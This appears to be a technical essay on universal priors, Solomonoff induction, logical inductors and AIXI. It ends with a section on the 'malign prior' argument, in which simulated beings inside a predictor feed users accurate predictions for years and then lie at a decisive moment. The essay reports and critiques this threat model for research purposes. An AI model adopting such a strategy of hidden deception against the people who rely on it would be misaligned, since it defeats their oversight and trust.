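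More importantly, the cap is a property of one particular algorithm. If we overwrite that algorithm's prices up to day 10^100, the result still meets the criterion, but the cap may no longer hold. Kosoy agreed that not being exploited is too weak a property by itself, and likened it to the theorem that Bayesians with suitable priors eventually agree. Kosoy calls the property dominance, because the market dominates the trader. Kosoy thought that proving this weak property was still a hard and necessary step, and that the construction probably has stronger properties that nobody had yet formulated. The critic accepted that combining traders might lead to good practical methods, but did not think the theorems about exploitation gave any extra reason to expect this.

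### The order of the traders

The cap depends on a trader's weight, so how useful the guarantee is depends on which traders get large weights. The original algorithm takes traders in whatever order a program lists them and halves the weight at each place. If the list runs through programs from shortest to longest, a trader with a 100-bit program may come at about place 2^100, which gives it a weight of about 2^(−2^100). The number of digits in its cap is then itself a number about 30 digits long.

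Kosoy proposed weighting traders by description length instead, as Solomonoff's prior does with programs. A trader with a 100-bit program would get a weight of 2^−100, and with a budget of $1 its cap would be about 8 × 10^30 dollars. That is still far too large to be useful, but a trader with a 20-bit program would have a cap of about $6 million regardless of its position on the list. Kosoy's theorem allows these weights because it holds for any positive weights that keep the firm's total possible loss finite.

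A trader's weight doesn't determine when it joins the firm. If the firm admits one trader a day, trader number 2^100 has no influence for the first 10^30 days, whatever its weight. Kosoy replied that the proof used a finite sum for convenience, and that the firm could include all the traders from the start if their bets are bounded. That is enough for a theory that ignores computing time, but an algorithm that has to finish each day's work must still decide which traders to run first.

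The critic thought that whether such methods work well would depend on the choice of order, not on the criterion. The critic compared them with structural risk minimisation, a statistical method for choosing among increasingly rich families of rules, such as polynomials of increasing degree. A polynomial of degree nine can pass exactly through any ten points with different horizontal positions, so a perfect fit to ten points is no evidence that it will predict the eleventh. The method's bound on future error includes a penalty that grows with the richness of the family, which gives a reason to try simple families first. An arbitrary order would do just as well in the limit but much worse on ten points. Kosoy answered that the order used in statistics also expresses a prior expectation that simple rules will fit, and that traders could be ordered in the same way.

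Both positions hold that the quality of early prices depends on a choice that the criterion leaves open, and Vice shows how much that choice can matter. The ordinary firm already contains a version of Vice for every target price that a program can specify, each with a limited budget. Raising one of them to full size with no budget limit is enough to fix the price of an undecided sentence for ever. Weighting traders by description length would favour simple ones, but the length of a trader's program depends on the universal machine that runs it. Kosoy didn't know whether different machines would produce similar logical inductors, and the time limits on traders complicate the question, because translating a program from one machine to another can change how long it takes to run.

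## The view that dominance needs a well-chosen machine

Many people who like Solomonoff's prior accept that some universal priors are absurd, and conclude only that nobody should use those. They see dominance as one requirement on a prior, and think that choosing a natural universal machine, something like an ordinary programming language, meets the others. After a thousand 1s, the resulting prior favors another 1, because in an ordinary language the program for "every bit is 1" is shorter than the program for a thousand 1s followed by 0s. But it is hard to define "natural" without just listing the predictions we wanted.

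### Grue emeralds and gruesome languages

Suppose people have examined ten emeralds and found them all green. Following Goodman, call an emerald "grue" if it is green and among the first ten examined, or blue and examined later. All ten are then grue as well as green. But "all emeralds are green" predicts the next one will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts it will be blue.

Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Defining "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue" requires mentioning a count. But let "bleen" mean blue if among the first ten and green if later. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if among the first ten, bleen if later", which mentions the count too.

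Neth's gruesome machines illustrate the same point. If 0 stands for green and 1 for blue, a two-line Python loop prints 0s forever ("green"), while Neth's program for ten 0s followed by 1s ("grue") takes six lines. Now suppose a modified Python reverses every bit a program prints after the first ten. In this language, the two-line loop prints ten 0s and then 1s, and the six-line program prints 0s forever. The modified language can still express every program, so it is as universal as Python, but it makes "grue" simpler than "green".

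Even choosing Python wouldn't guarantee sensible predictions, because they also depend on how a person turns observations into bits. Neth mentions this worry but sets it aside. Suppose someone writes 0 for every grue emerald and has recorded ten 0s after seeing ten green emeralds. Python's prior would then favour another 0, which would now mean a blue emerald.

### Stricter definitions of universality

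Gruesome machines might fail a stricter definition of a universal machine. Young distinguishes three classes of machine. A machine is surjective if it can print every finite string, and optimal if its prior dominates the prior of every other machine. It is universal by adjunction if, for each machine, some codeword makes it behave exactly like that machine from then on. Every machine that is universal by adjunction is optimal, and every optimal machine is surjective, but neither converse is true.

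For example, a machine that copies its input to its output is surjective but not optimal. If its input is coin tosses, it gives a run of n 0s a probability of 2^−n. A machine that prints only 0s gives the same run probability 1. Since 2^−n falls below any positive constant as n grows, the first machine's distribution does not dominate the second's.

The difference between optimal machines and those that are universal by adjunction is subtler. Wood and colleagues take any universal prior, halve the probability of every string of two or more bits, and give each possible first bit a probability of one half. The new prior still dominates everything the original did, with constants at worst half as large. But no machine that is universal by adjunction can produce it, because such a machine can imitate one that never prints anything. It therefore has some chance of printing nothing, an outcome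 to which the new prior gives zero probability.

So the stricter definition excludes some dominating priors, but for a reason unrelated to sensible belief. From the third bit on, the excluded prior makes exactly the same predictions as the original prior it came from, because the halving cancels out. If the original is a gruesome Solomonoff prior, the original remains in the class.

The odd machine from earlier, which prints a thousand 1s and then 0s unless its input starts with twenty 0s, also meets the stricter definition. Wood and colleagues also require a universal machine to print nothing unless its input starts with a codeword. This requirement doesn't rule out any priors, even those of machines with built-in extras, because Young proves that dropping it adds no new ones.

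Something similar happens with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, compare two requirements for the machine that runs the programs. Kolmogorov required only that its shortest programs be at most a constant longer than any other machine's, while Solomonoff required that the machine be able to run any other machine's programs after a suitable prefix. A machine that accepts only programs of even length can satisfy Kolmogorov's requirement but not Solomonoff's.

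Nevertheless, for every machine that satisfies Kolmogorov's definition, there is a machine that satisfies Solomonoff's and assigns each string the same complexity as the first machine does. The proof uses the fact that a program starting with a long enough block of 0s is never the shortest program for anything, because the block has a shorter description. One can therefore place a universal machine behind such a block without changing any complexity. The odd machine with the twenty 0s has its universal part behind a block of 0s in much the same way.

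### Other inputs, same priors

Solomonoff's construction doesn't need a fair coin. In *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), Sterkenburg proved that other inputs lead to the same set of priors. For example, the coin could come up 0 nine times out of ten. A program of ten 0s would then have a weight of about 0.35, and a program of ten 1s a weight of one ten-billionth, although both are ten bits long.

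Any computable source of input can replace the fair coin if it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, subject to a technical condition on which machines it can feed. As the machine varies, each such source yields exactly the same priors as the coin. Sterkenburg combines this result with Wood and colleagues' proof about weighted mixtures into a representation theorem, which shows that very different descriptions pick out the same objects.

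The theorem means that choosing a natural machine amounts to choosing a set of weights. It also weakens the connection between these priors and short programs, since only one of the ways of describing the priors involves short programs.

### Averaging over every machine

If no single machine deserves special treatment, a reasoner could average the priors of all machines. Young calls the weights in such an average a hyperprior, and proves that the result is itself a Solomonoff prior on some machine. The simple part of the proof is that each machine's prior is a weighted mixture of semimeasures, so an average of these priors is also a weighted mixture, with the weights multiplied through.

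The converse matters more here, because it means that every Solomonoff prior, however gruesome, is also an average over all universal machines. Let ξ be a gruesome prior and let c be any average over all machines. Since c is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, it is one of the components of ξ, with a weight of, say, 0.002. Take away half of that weight and divide what is left of the mixture by 0.999. The result, ξ′, is still a Solomonoff prior, and

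ξ = 0.999 · ξ′ + 0.001 · c.

Because c includes every machine, the right-hand side averages over all of them, but it puts nearly all its weight on a single gruesome one.

Averaging therefore replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of a hyperprior, as Young acknowledges. Adding or removing machines that aren't universal doesn't change the set of possible results, provided that every universal machine stays in. Young concludes that a useful definition of natural machines has to leave out some universal machines or restrict the weights.

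### Learning the machine from earlier data

Young's own proposal uses past data to adjust the hyperprior. The reasoner has a collection of separate sequences, such as the documents used to train a language model. Each machine predicts every sequence from a fresh start. After each sequence, the reasoner multiplies each machine's weight by the probability it assigned to that sequence. The sequences are kept separate because joining them into one long string, though simpler, could introduce patterns that none of them contains, for instance if someone had sorted them.

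Young proves a bound like the one for single sequences. If the hyperprior gives a machine weight h, then the reasoner's total loss over the whole collection exceeds that machine's by less than log₂(1/h) bits, however many sequences there are. The average extra loss per sequence therefore falls towards 0 as the number of sequences grows.

The prior Y from earlier, which expects a 0 after a thousand 1s, was built from the sensible prior X. Suppose the hyperprior gives Y a weight of 0.999999 and X a weight of 0.000001, and each sequence in the collection is a run of 1,001 1s. Y gives such a run a millionth of the probability that X does. After one run the two weights are about equal, and after two runs X has about a million times the weight of Y.

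If X loses 10 bits on each run, the reasoner wrongly expects a 0 near the end of each of the first two runs. It makes the second mistake even though the weights were equal when that run began, because Y predicts the first thousand 1s better than X and so regains weight. On the third run, the reasoner gives the last 1 a probability of about 99.9%. Starting with the wrong machine adds about 19.9 bits of loss in total, as the bound requires.

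This is better than choosing a machine by taste, since the reasoner can point to data that support the choice. But it corrects only faults that show up in the data. The copying prior, for example, agrees with X on all strings of up to a thousand bits and then gives 0s a probability close to 1. If no sequence in the collection is longer than a thousand bits, the ratio of the copying prior's weight to X's never changes, even after a billion sequences. So if the hyperprior gives the copying prior more weight than X at the start, it will still do so when the first longer sequence arrives.

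### A random walk among machines

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), tried to derive weights from the machines themselves. In his motivating example, s is a string of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine, U_nice, gives s a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. Another, U_bad, prints s if its input is 0, and if its input starts with 1, it runs U_nice on the rest. U_bad is universal and gives s a probability of more than one half. But U_bad needs just one extra bit to imitate U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million extra bits, a copy of s, to imitate U_bad.

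Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate, so a random process of imitation should rarely reach them. After reading a bit, a machine treats the rest of its input as some machine would, often a different one. Müller's random walk feeds a universal machine a random bit, moves to the machine it has become, and repeats, avoiding any bit that would destroy universality. The walk goes straight from U_bad to U_nice, but returning takes about a million particular bits. If the walk's long-run chance of being at each machine settled to a fixed value, and these values added up to 1, they would form a stationary distribution, which would give the machines weights that nobody had to choose.

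No stationary distribution exists. Müller constructs an infinite series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Each machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all 0, it becomes an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it becomes Mᵢ₊₁. Every machine in the series is universal because it can switch to the ordinary machine, but the switch becomes less likely at each step. With random bits, the chance of not switching is 1/2 at M₁, 3/4 at M₂ and 7/8 at M₃, and the chance of never switching when starting from M₁ is about 0.289.

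A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has about a 29% chance of moving along the series forever. Since the walk can reach M₁ from any universal machine, its long-run chance of being at any particular machine is 0. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. For example, suppose every machine in the set returns to one reference machine whenever a certain ten-bit word appears in its input. The reference machine then gets a weight of at least 1/1,024. But somebody has to choose the word and the reference machine, and different choices lead to different weights.

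Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. A computable rule can rename strings so that each string is the new name of exactly one string. If we apply any such rule to everything the machines print, the resulting machines imitate one another through exactly the same inputs as the originals did, so ease of imitation can't distinguish the two groups.

The reversing language is a renamed version of Python in this sense. Any prefix that makes Python behave like the reversing language also makes the reversing language behave like Python, because reversing a bit twice restores it. Müller proves that a machine and its renamed version have equal weight in any set of machines that has a stationary distribution and is closed under the renaming and its inverse.

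Equal weights have an awkward result for the emeralds, because a reasoner who treats green and grue equally thinks the eleventh emerald is as likely to be green as not. Python's prior and its reversed counterpart give ten 0s the same probability, and whatever probability one gives to a further 0, the other gives to a 1. Once the probabilities of the two bits are scaled to sum to 1, the average of the two priors gives each bit a probability of exactly one half.

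Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because each has to deal with renaming. The theorems cover only this random walk. The argument extends easily to any rule that depends only on how machines imitate one another, but it might not apply to a rule that uses other information, such as facts about the physical world.

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, describe Algorithmic Idealism, a model that takes an observer's successive states as basic instead of an external world. It uses Solomonoff's probabilities as the chances of the observer's next state, but its statistical claims are limited to those that hold for every choice of universal machine. A predictor who adopted this restriction would keep the convergence theorems, but after seeing a thousand 1s could conclude only that the probability of another 1 is neither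 0 nor 1.

### Machines that look badly designed

Informal defences of natural machines often appeal to good design. The odd machine contains a routine for printing a thousand 1s and then 0s. An engineer could delete that routine, and the machine could still run every program that an ordinary machine can. The routine is wasteful at best, and may be a sign that the designer was confused or somebody tampered with the machine.

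This is a reasonable argument against additions like the one in U_bad, but it is weaker against the reversing language. A Python programmer would see a needless counter in the reversing language's print instruction, while someone brought up on the reversing language would see one in Python's, where it undoes the normal reversal after ten bits. Counting parts doesn't settle the dispute, because the number of parts depends on what counts as one part, just as the length of a program depends on the language.

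A prior is supposed to come before any data. Building both printers and looking inside to see which contains a counter would persuade most people, but it relies on experience of physical devices. Choosing Python because the known laws of physics have short programs in it also relies on experience. These may be good reasons for using a particular machine today, but they are evidence of the kind that Young's method would learn from.

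In a 1965 passage that Bauwens and colleagues quote, Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine non-arbitrarily. But he expected complexities on "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes.

A difference of a few hundred bits can have an enormous effect on a single prediction, even though it hardly matters when describing a novel. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that changing the machine can raise a hypothesis's prior weight by a factor of at most 4^c, where c is the largest difference in length between the two machines' shortest programs for any hypothesis. If c is 300, this bound is about 4 × 10^180, so a machine within a few hundred bits of Python isn't necessarily sensible.

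Ebtekar and colleagues propose settling on a Schelling point, a choice that people can coordinate on because it stands out. Everyone would adopt the same minimal machine as a reference and treat their favourite programming languages as background knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues think the exact choice would matter little if the machine kept the hidden constants in the theorems small. A shared machine would make people's predictions easier to compare, but it wouldn't make them sensible, since a community that grew up with "grue" could just as easily agree on the reversing language.

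### Sterkenburg's reply

Sterkenburg objects that the theory of universal prediction justifies all Solomonoff priors equally, so any argument for one machine has to come from outside that theory. He says such arguments "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". An inductive bias is an assumption that helps a learner with some kinds of data and hinders it with others. Every usable learning method has one, and Solomonoff's theory was attractive because it seemed to offer a method without one.

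Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. The convergence proof needs only dominance, which a mixture gets from positive weights of any size. The proof would still work if longer programs got more weight than shorter ones up to a length of a trillion bits. Every predictor also corresponds to some way of assigning lengths to descriptions, in which the strings it gives higher probability have shorter descriptions. In that sense every predictor, even one that predicts blue emeralds, favors simplicity by its own standard.

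Some preference for short programs is unavoidable in the long run. If the weights add up to at most 1, no more than a thousand hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,000 or above, so all sufficiently long programs must have smaller weights. But this doesn't determine which hypotheses come first or favour green over grue.

Sterkenburg's reply refutes the claim that dominance, or the mathematics of program length, determines which machine is sensible. It is a much weaker objection to someone who admits that a natural machine is an inductive bias and defends it as a good one. Some biases are better than others, and past data can support one over another, as in Young's method. But on this defence, the reasonable belief after a thousand 1s comes from the bias, which needs a justification that dominance can't provide.

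Dominance still adds something to a good bias. A mixture of "every bit is 1" and a fair coin has a sensible bias about runs of 1s, but on the sequence 010101… it assigns probability one half to every bit after the first. A Solomonoff prior on a natural machine can have the same bias about runs and still learn the alternating pattern.

Simplicity also affects how fast a reasoner learns, because the regret bound depends on codeword length. If emeralds turned out to be grue, a reasoner who started with Python would lose at most a fixed number of bits more than one who started with the reversing language. That number is the length of the prefix that makes Python reverse its output after the tenth bit.

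## Whether a bounded number of errors can still ruin decisions

A reasoner who wrongly expects the next emerald to be blue soon finds out, because the emerald turns up whatever the reasoner believed. All the bounds on prediction loss depend on evidence arriving regardless of belief. But an agent that chooses its own actions can predict everything it sees perfectly and still make poor decisions forever, because it may never see the evidence that would correct it. For example, if it believes that a harmless mushroom is deadly, it won't eat the mushroom, so nothing it sees will count against the belief.

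### AIXI

In 2000, Hutter defined AIXI, the reward-maximising agent from the fifth test of sensible belief. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each sequence of observations and rewards for any sequence of actions. AIXI's prior is a mixture of all lower semicomputable environments, each with a positive weight. A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history, and its value is its expected average reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. AIXI follows a policy with the highest value under its mixture.

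This mixture dominates every environment in the class, so AIXI's predictions converge much as Solomonoff's do, but only for the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* explains that AIXI learns the value of its own policy but generally not the value of policies it doesn't follow.

The regret bound for prediction does not carry over to total reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, shows this with a single irreversible choice. Suppose that in one world the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the right door to 0 forever, while in another world the rewards are swapped. A predictor that gives each world a weight of one half loses at most one bit more than a predictor that knows which world it is in. But whichever door an agent opens, there is one world in which it has m fewer units of reward after m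 steps than if it had opened the other door. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected shortfall of m/2 in both worlds.

### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter construct two universal priors under which AIXI acts badly. One of them, the indifference prior, affects an agent whose objective counts only its first m rewards. Suppose the agent has two buttons, 0 and 1. The prior uses a modified universal machine that first reads m extra random bits, one for each step. When a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's button choice before passing it to an ordinary universal machine.

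Under the resulting prior, pressing button 1 has the same effect on average as pressing button 0. Experience doesn't help, because each step has its own random bit. If the agent has pressed button 1 a hundred times in a row and earned a reward each time, it may expect more rewards, but it expects them equally from both buttons. Every policy is therefore optimal, including one that never earns anything, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

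The modified machine is universal, since putting m zeros in front of any program restores the ordinary behaviour. But for a lifetime of 1,000 steps, that prefix is 1,000 bits long, and the machine has no program of 1,000 bits or fewer. Leike and Hutter call this choice of machine unnatural. The machine also has to match the agent's lifetime, so the result fails if the agent lives longer than the designer planned.

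### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior needs a much smaller change to the machine. Choose any computable policy, however foolish, and call it the dogma. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Now define a threatening version of ξ that gives exactly the same probabilities as ξ while the agent follows the dogma, but gives a reward of 0 at every step from the first departure onwards. In the thesis's version of the construction, the new prior is

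ξ′ = (1 − ε) · (threatening version of ξ) + ε · ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. This is still a universal mixture, by the mixing lemma described earlier.

While the agent follows the dogma, both parts of ξ′ make the same predictions, so no observation changes their weights. If the agent departs, it expects no reward from the threatening part and at most 1 from ξ, so departing has a value of at most ε. Following the dogma has the same value under ξ′ as under ξ, and as long as that value is above ε, the dogma's next action is the only optimal one.

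Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.1 at every step, the right lever gives 1, and the dogma is "always pull left". Let ε be 0.01. Once the agent has learned the left lever's reward, it values pulling left at about 0.1. It values pulling right at no more than 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so it keeps pulling left. After a million steps, it has collected 100,000 units of reward instead of the million it would have collected by always pulling right.

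Despite its false belief about the right lever, the agent has the same log loss as one that uses ξ and pulls the same lever, because ξ and ξ′ assign the same probability to everything that happens. A single pull of the right lever would refute the threat, because the threatening part assigns probability 0 to a reward of 1.

The agent can stop following the dogma if the reward for following it is low enough. If the left lever gave a reward of only 0.005, the agent would have reason to switch once ξ gave the right lever a value above 0.5, because 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. A smaller ε would prevent this switch, and even with ε at one in a billion, the new machine needs only about 30 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

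The same trick can make AIXI fail even at prediction, if the agent is rewarded for guessing bits correctly. Suppose the dogma prescribes a correct guess for every third bit and a wrong guess for all the others, for an average reward of 1/3. An agent with a long horizon will keep following it, although guessing at random would average 1/2. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at this task. It succeeds because it expects almost no reward from following the dogma whenever the dogma prescribes a wrong guess, so the threat can't make the other guess look worse.

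### Criteria that every policy meets

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI has been proved Pareto optimal, and its defenders could cite that theorem, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Their proof takes any policy and any rival that does better somewhere, and constructs an environment where the rival does worse. Suppose a rival does better than "always pull left" in some environment. The two policies must then disagree after some history. A program can reproduce this history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent pulls left and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse in this environment, so it can't be at least as good everywhere. The program only has to store a finite history and one action, so the environment is computable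 even if the original policy is not. Every policy therefore meets the criterion, so it gives no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that always pulls left.

The other main argument was that AIXI has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. A policy's score is the sum of its values in each environment, weighted by a universal prior. This sum is the policy's value under the mixture, so AIXI has the highest score by definition if the measure and the agent use the same prior.

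With different priors, the result can reverse. An agent with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure based on ξ. An ordinary AIXI can also score badly if the measure is changed. Suppose the measure gives weight 0.999 to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to 0 forever and every other first action leads to 1 forever. AIXI then scores less than 0.001, while any policy that starts with a different action scores more than 0.999. For any chosen margin, there is a universal prior under which even "do nothing" scores within that margin of the top. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

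### Too little exploration on any machine

Someone who believes in natural machines could reply that nobody should use an indifference or dogmatic prior. An earlier result by Laurent Orseau (2010, 2013) is harder to avoid because it applies to every universal prior. Orseau proved that for each one, there is a computable environment in which AIXI's value stays below the best attainable value forever.

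In the version of the proof in Leike's thesis, the agent starts in an environment where a safe action gives a reward of 1/2. The other action leads into a corridor that gives no reward before returning the agent to the start. The corridor gets longer the later the agent enters it, so a visit at step t leaves at most a fraction 1/t of the future reward the agent cares about.

If the agent entered the corridor infinitely often, it would learn to predict the consequences of its own behaviour, and the value it expected from entering would fall towards 0. But its weight on the true environment never falls below the initial weight. If that weight is 0.02, the agent always expects at least 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01 from the best policy, so it eventually stops entering the corridor.

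Now take another environment that is identical up to that point, except that the other action later leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent has stopped trying that action, so it earns 1/2 at every step when it could earn 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect. This failure is milder than the dogmatic prior's, and the environment has to be tailored to the agent, but it shows that even a sensible prior doesn't ensure enough exploration.

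### Adding exploration

One remedy would be for the agent to spend its first t steps on whatever actions give it the most information, then act as AIXI does. Leike shows that this would work if t were large enough for the environment, but the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it can't tell when to stop exploring.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, keeps returning to exploration instead. It usually behaves like AIXI, but whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, which shrinks over time, it explores for one full horizon. If the horizon grows more slowly than the time elapsed, the average gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value tends to 0 with probability 1. This holds in every environment in the class, whatever the prior weights.

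Another method, Thompson sampling, draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment until it reaches the horizon, and then draws again. Leike's thesis proves that the expected gap tends to 0 in every environment in the class, without any condition on how the horizon grows.

Thompson sampling's guarantee holds for every prior, so the agent eventually overcomes the dogma about the levers, but the prior determines how long that takes. Suppose ε is 0.01 and ξ gives a weight of 0.2 to environments in which the right lever is better. The agent draws one of these with probability 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, so it takes about 500 draws on average before it tries the right lever. If ε is one in a billion, it takes about five billion draws.

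Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. In another example from the thesis, one arm of a slot machine reliably pays 0.99, one of a thousand other arms pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 pulls, an agent that sticks with the reliable arm falls 10 units short of the best possible total. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms before finding the best one, so it falls about 500 units short.

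Some mistakes are also irreversible. An agent whose value must approach the best attainable value in every environment has to try actions that look disastrous, because one of them might lead to a large reward. If one of those actions permanently leaves the agent with no reward, the agent still meets the criterion, because all its later actions are equally good.

Leike therefore also considers environments he calls recoverable, in which an agent that has acted as badly as possible for a long time can switch to the best policy and then do almost as well as if it had followed that policy all along. The environment with two doors is not recoverable. In recoverable environments, Thompson sampling's average shortfall per step tends to 0 under mild conditions on how the agent discounts later rewards.

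The agents in these results avoid the permanent failure that the dogmatic prior causes, at least where mistakes are reversible. They avoid it because they act differently from AIXI, which would not explore enough however strong its prior's dominance. The results also hold only in the limit, so an agent can still behave in any way for the first trillion steps.

### Reasoners inside short programs

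The dogmatic prior needs a machine designed to mislead the agent. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post, "What does the universal prior actually look like?", that Solomonoff's prior might mislead decision-makers even on an ordinary machine. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument step by step.

Solomonoff's prior M doesn't penalise programs for taking a long time to run, so a short program that simulates an entire universe can have a large weight. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, takes less than a hundred bytes to program and can produce very complicated patterns. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify both a universe in which intelligent beings evolve and a rule for reading bits from some part of it.

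These beings might work out that their universe contributes to M. They could also identify the places a short program would be most likely to read bits from, such as the cells that were on at the start, and control what appears there. They would have a motive to do this if people in other universes used M to make important decisions, such as which computer program to run next. By simulating those people's worlds, the beings could reproduce the data a decision-maker had seen so far. They could do this for years and then give a false continuation at the decisive moment.

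Whether this matters depends on how much weight such programs have compared with honest ones. Suppose an honest program has to describe our laws of physics and then pick out one sensor among 10^30 places. Picking out the sensor takes about 100 bits. The beings care only about places where somebody is using M for an important decision. If there are a trillion such places and the beings choose one at random, picking the right one takes only about 40 bits, 60 fewer than the honest program needs for that step.

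The malign program also has to describe the beings' universe and the place from which to read its output, which counts against this saving. If this takes 50 bits more than describing our physics, the malign program has about a thousand times the honest program's weight, and if it takes 70 bits more, the ratio is reversed. Nobody knows the real figures, which also depend on the choice of machine.

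The regret bound doesn't rule out an error that ruins a decision. If the honest program is 1,000 bits long, the bound allows M to lose up to 1,000 bits in total. If the malign program has a thousand times the honest program's weight, it can make M give a false answer a probability of about 0.999. When the true answer is observed, M loses about 10 bits and the malign program loses all its weight. But by then the decision-maker has already acted, and may have run a program that nobody can stop.

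### Objections to the argument

A program with a lie written into it must be longer than one that only predicts honestly, because it has to specify when to start lying. Xu argues that this objection doesn't apply to the malign program, which contains only the rules of a universe. The beings who evolve in that universe decide when to lie, so the lie doesn't make the program any longer.

Another critic objected that the beings can't see which part of their universe the program reads, or whether it turns a given event into a 0 or a 1. The output rule has no effect on anything inside the simulation, so they can't learn about it by experiment. Christiano replied that they don't need to know, because they could send the same message through many channels that are simple to describe. Programs that read none of those channels would lose weight. The argument requires only that the beings' best guesses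 have more weight than a program that happens to read the right camera. The reply shows that ignorance of the output rule doesn't defeat the argument, but the actual weights remain as uncertain as before.

If many civilisations tried to influence the same decision, their efforts might also cancel out. Xu thinks this is unlikely, because weight falls exponentially with program length and one simple universe might outweigh the rest. Even a hundred equally powerful civilisations could avoid cancelling each other out by taking turns at random, each acting with a probability of 1%. But simulating other worlds takes resources that they might still prefer to use for something else.

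Nostalgebraist (2024) raises a deeper problem in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* Beings in a computable universe could influence M, but they couldn't reason about its users, because M is uncomputable and they can't simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They could simulate and reason about people who use a computable approximation, but a practical approximation would favour programs that run quickly. A program that simulates a whole universe before it predicts anything is very slow, so it would give the beings little influence over those people.

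A commenter replied that influence doesn't require an exact simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals the government trusts and exploit them without simulating it. Nostalgebraist answered that approximations can fail badly when a system refers to itself, as M does if it contains beings who reason about M. A small error in the beings' picture of M might then change the result completely. The objection doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that the usual presentations leave out a step.

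Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior. In his example, humanity asks an honest and extremely capable predictor whether its president will later approve of going to war with aliens or of giving in to their demands. The predictor reasons that important moments like this one happen rarely in reality but may occur in huge numbers of simulations that take little compute. If the simulators reward giving in, it predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

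Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is asking for a probability when the stakes differ. Suppose there are a million simulations for every real decision, and the simulators arrange for peace to win approval in all of them. The predictor then assigns "peace" a probability of 0.999999. But if the real decision affects a trillion times as much as each simulated one, it matters a million times as much as all the simulations combined, and people should do what works in reality. This correction is sensible, but it requires an estimate of the stakes, which a dominance guarantee doesn't provide.

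### The debate in 2025 and 2026

The topic page *Malign Prior Arguments* on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, lists ten posts. As of Demski's last edit in February 2026, the newest was Wyeth (2025), *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth had previously rejected the argument on the grounds that M reasons correctly, so if M takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation, we should too.

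Wyeth partly changed position after conversations with Demski, Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. Solomonoff's method doesn't assume that its observations come from a predictor inside the world it is predicting. Under M, the data could just as well come from inside a star. People know that a predictor's data come from a predictor, but a program that describes our universe directly needs extra bits to specify this. If beings in another universe simulate only decision-makers, a program that describes their universe can leave out most of that information. Wyeth reduces the dispute to roughly the comparison made above, whether describing the other universe takes more bits than pointing to one particular predictor in ours.

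Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, gives a version in which the two universes have the same laws of physics. If an advanced civilisation runs a trillion simulations of our planet, and each is about as easy to locate as the real one, the simulations together have far more weight than the real planet. The simulators could also stop a simulation after interfering with it and restart from an untouched copy, so the simulations' total weight wouldn't run out.

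Wyeth replies that a program must also specify the moment of interference. Only about two million moments can have a description of 20 bits or less, however long history lasts, so moments with short descriptions eventually become rare. M should therefore learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind, though Wyeth admits that this could take many years and that the danger would be greatest around important events.

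The argument also works only if the other universe is simple, produces intelligent life fairly early, has enormous computing power and contains beings who care about influencing universes they can never visit. Wyeth concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed, but guesses that M is probably not malign "in practice". Matolcsi also doubts that the problem matters in the real world, at least for now.

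Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about whether error bounds offer any protection. One preferred a computable version of Solomonoff's method that limits the length and running time of programs, and pointed out that it has a similar bound on total error. Another replied that a program with goals of its own could wait any length of time before making a false prediction, and offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bounds rule this out. The second commenter is right about the ordinary bound on total loss, because it doesn't limit when the losses occur.

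## Whether a usable predictor can keep the guarantee

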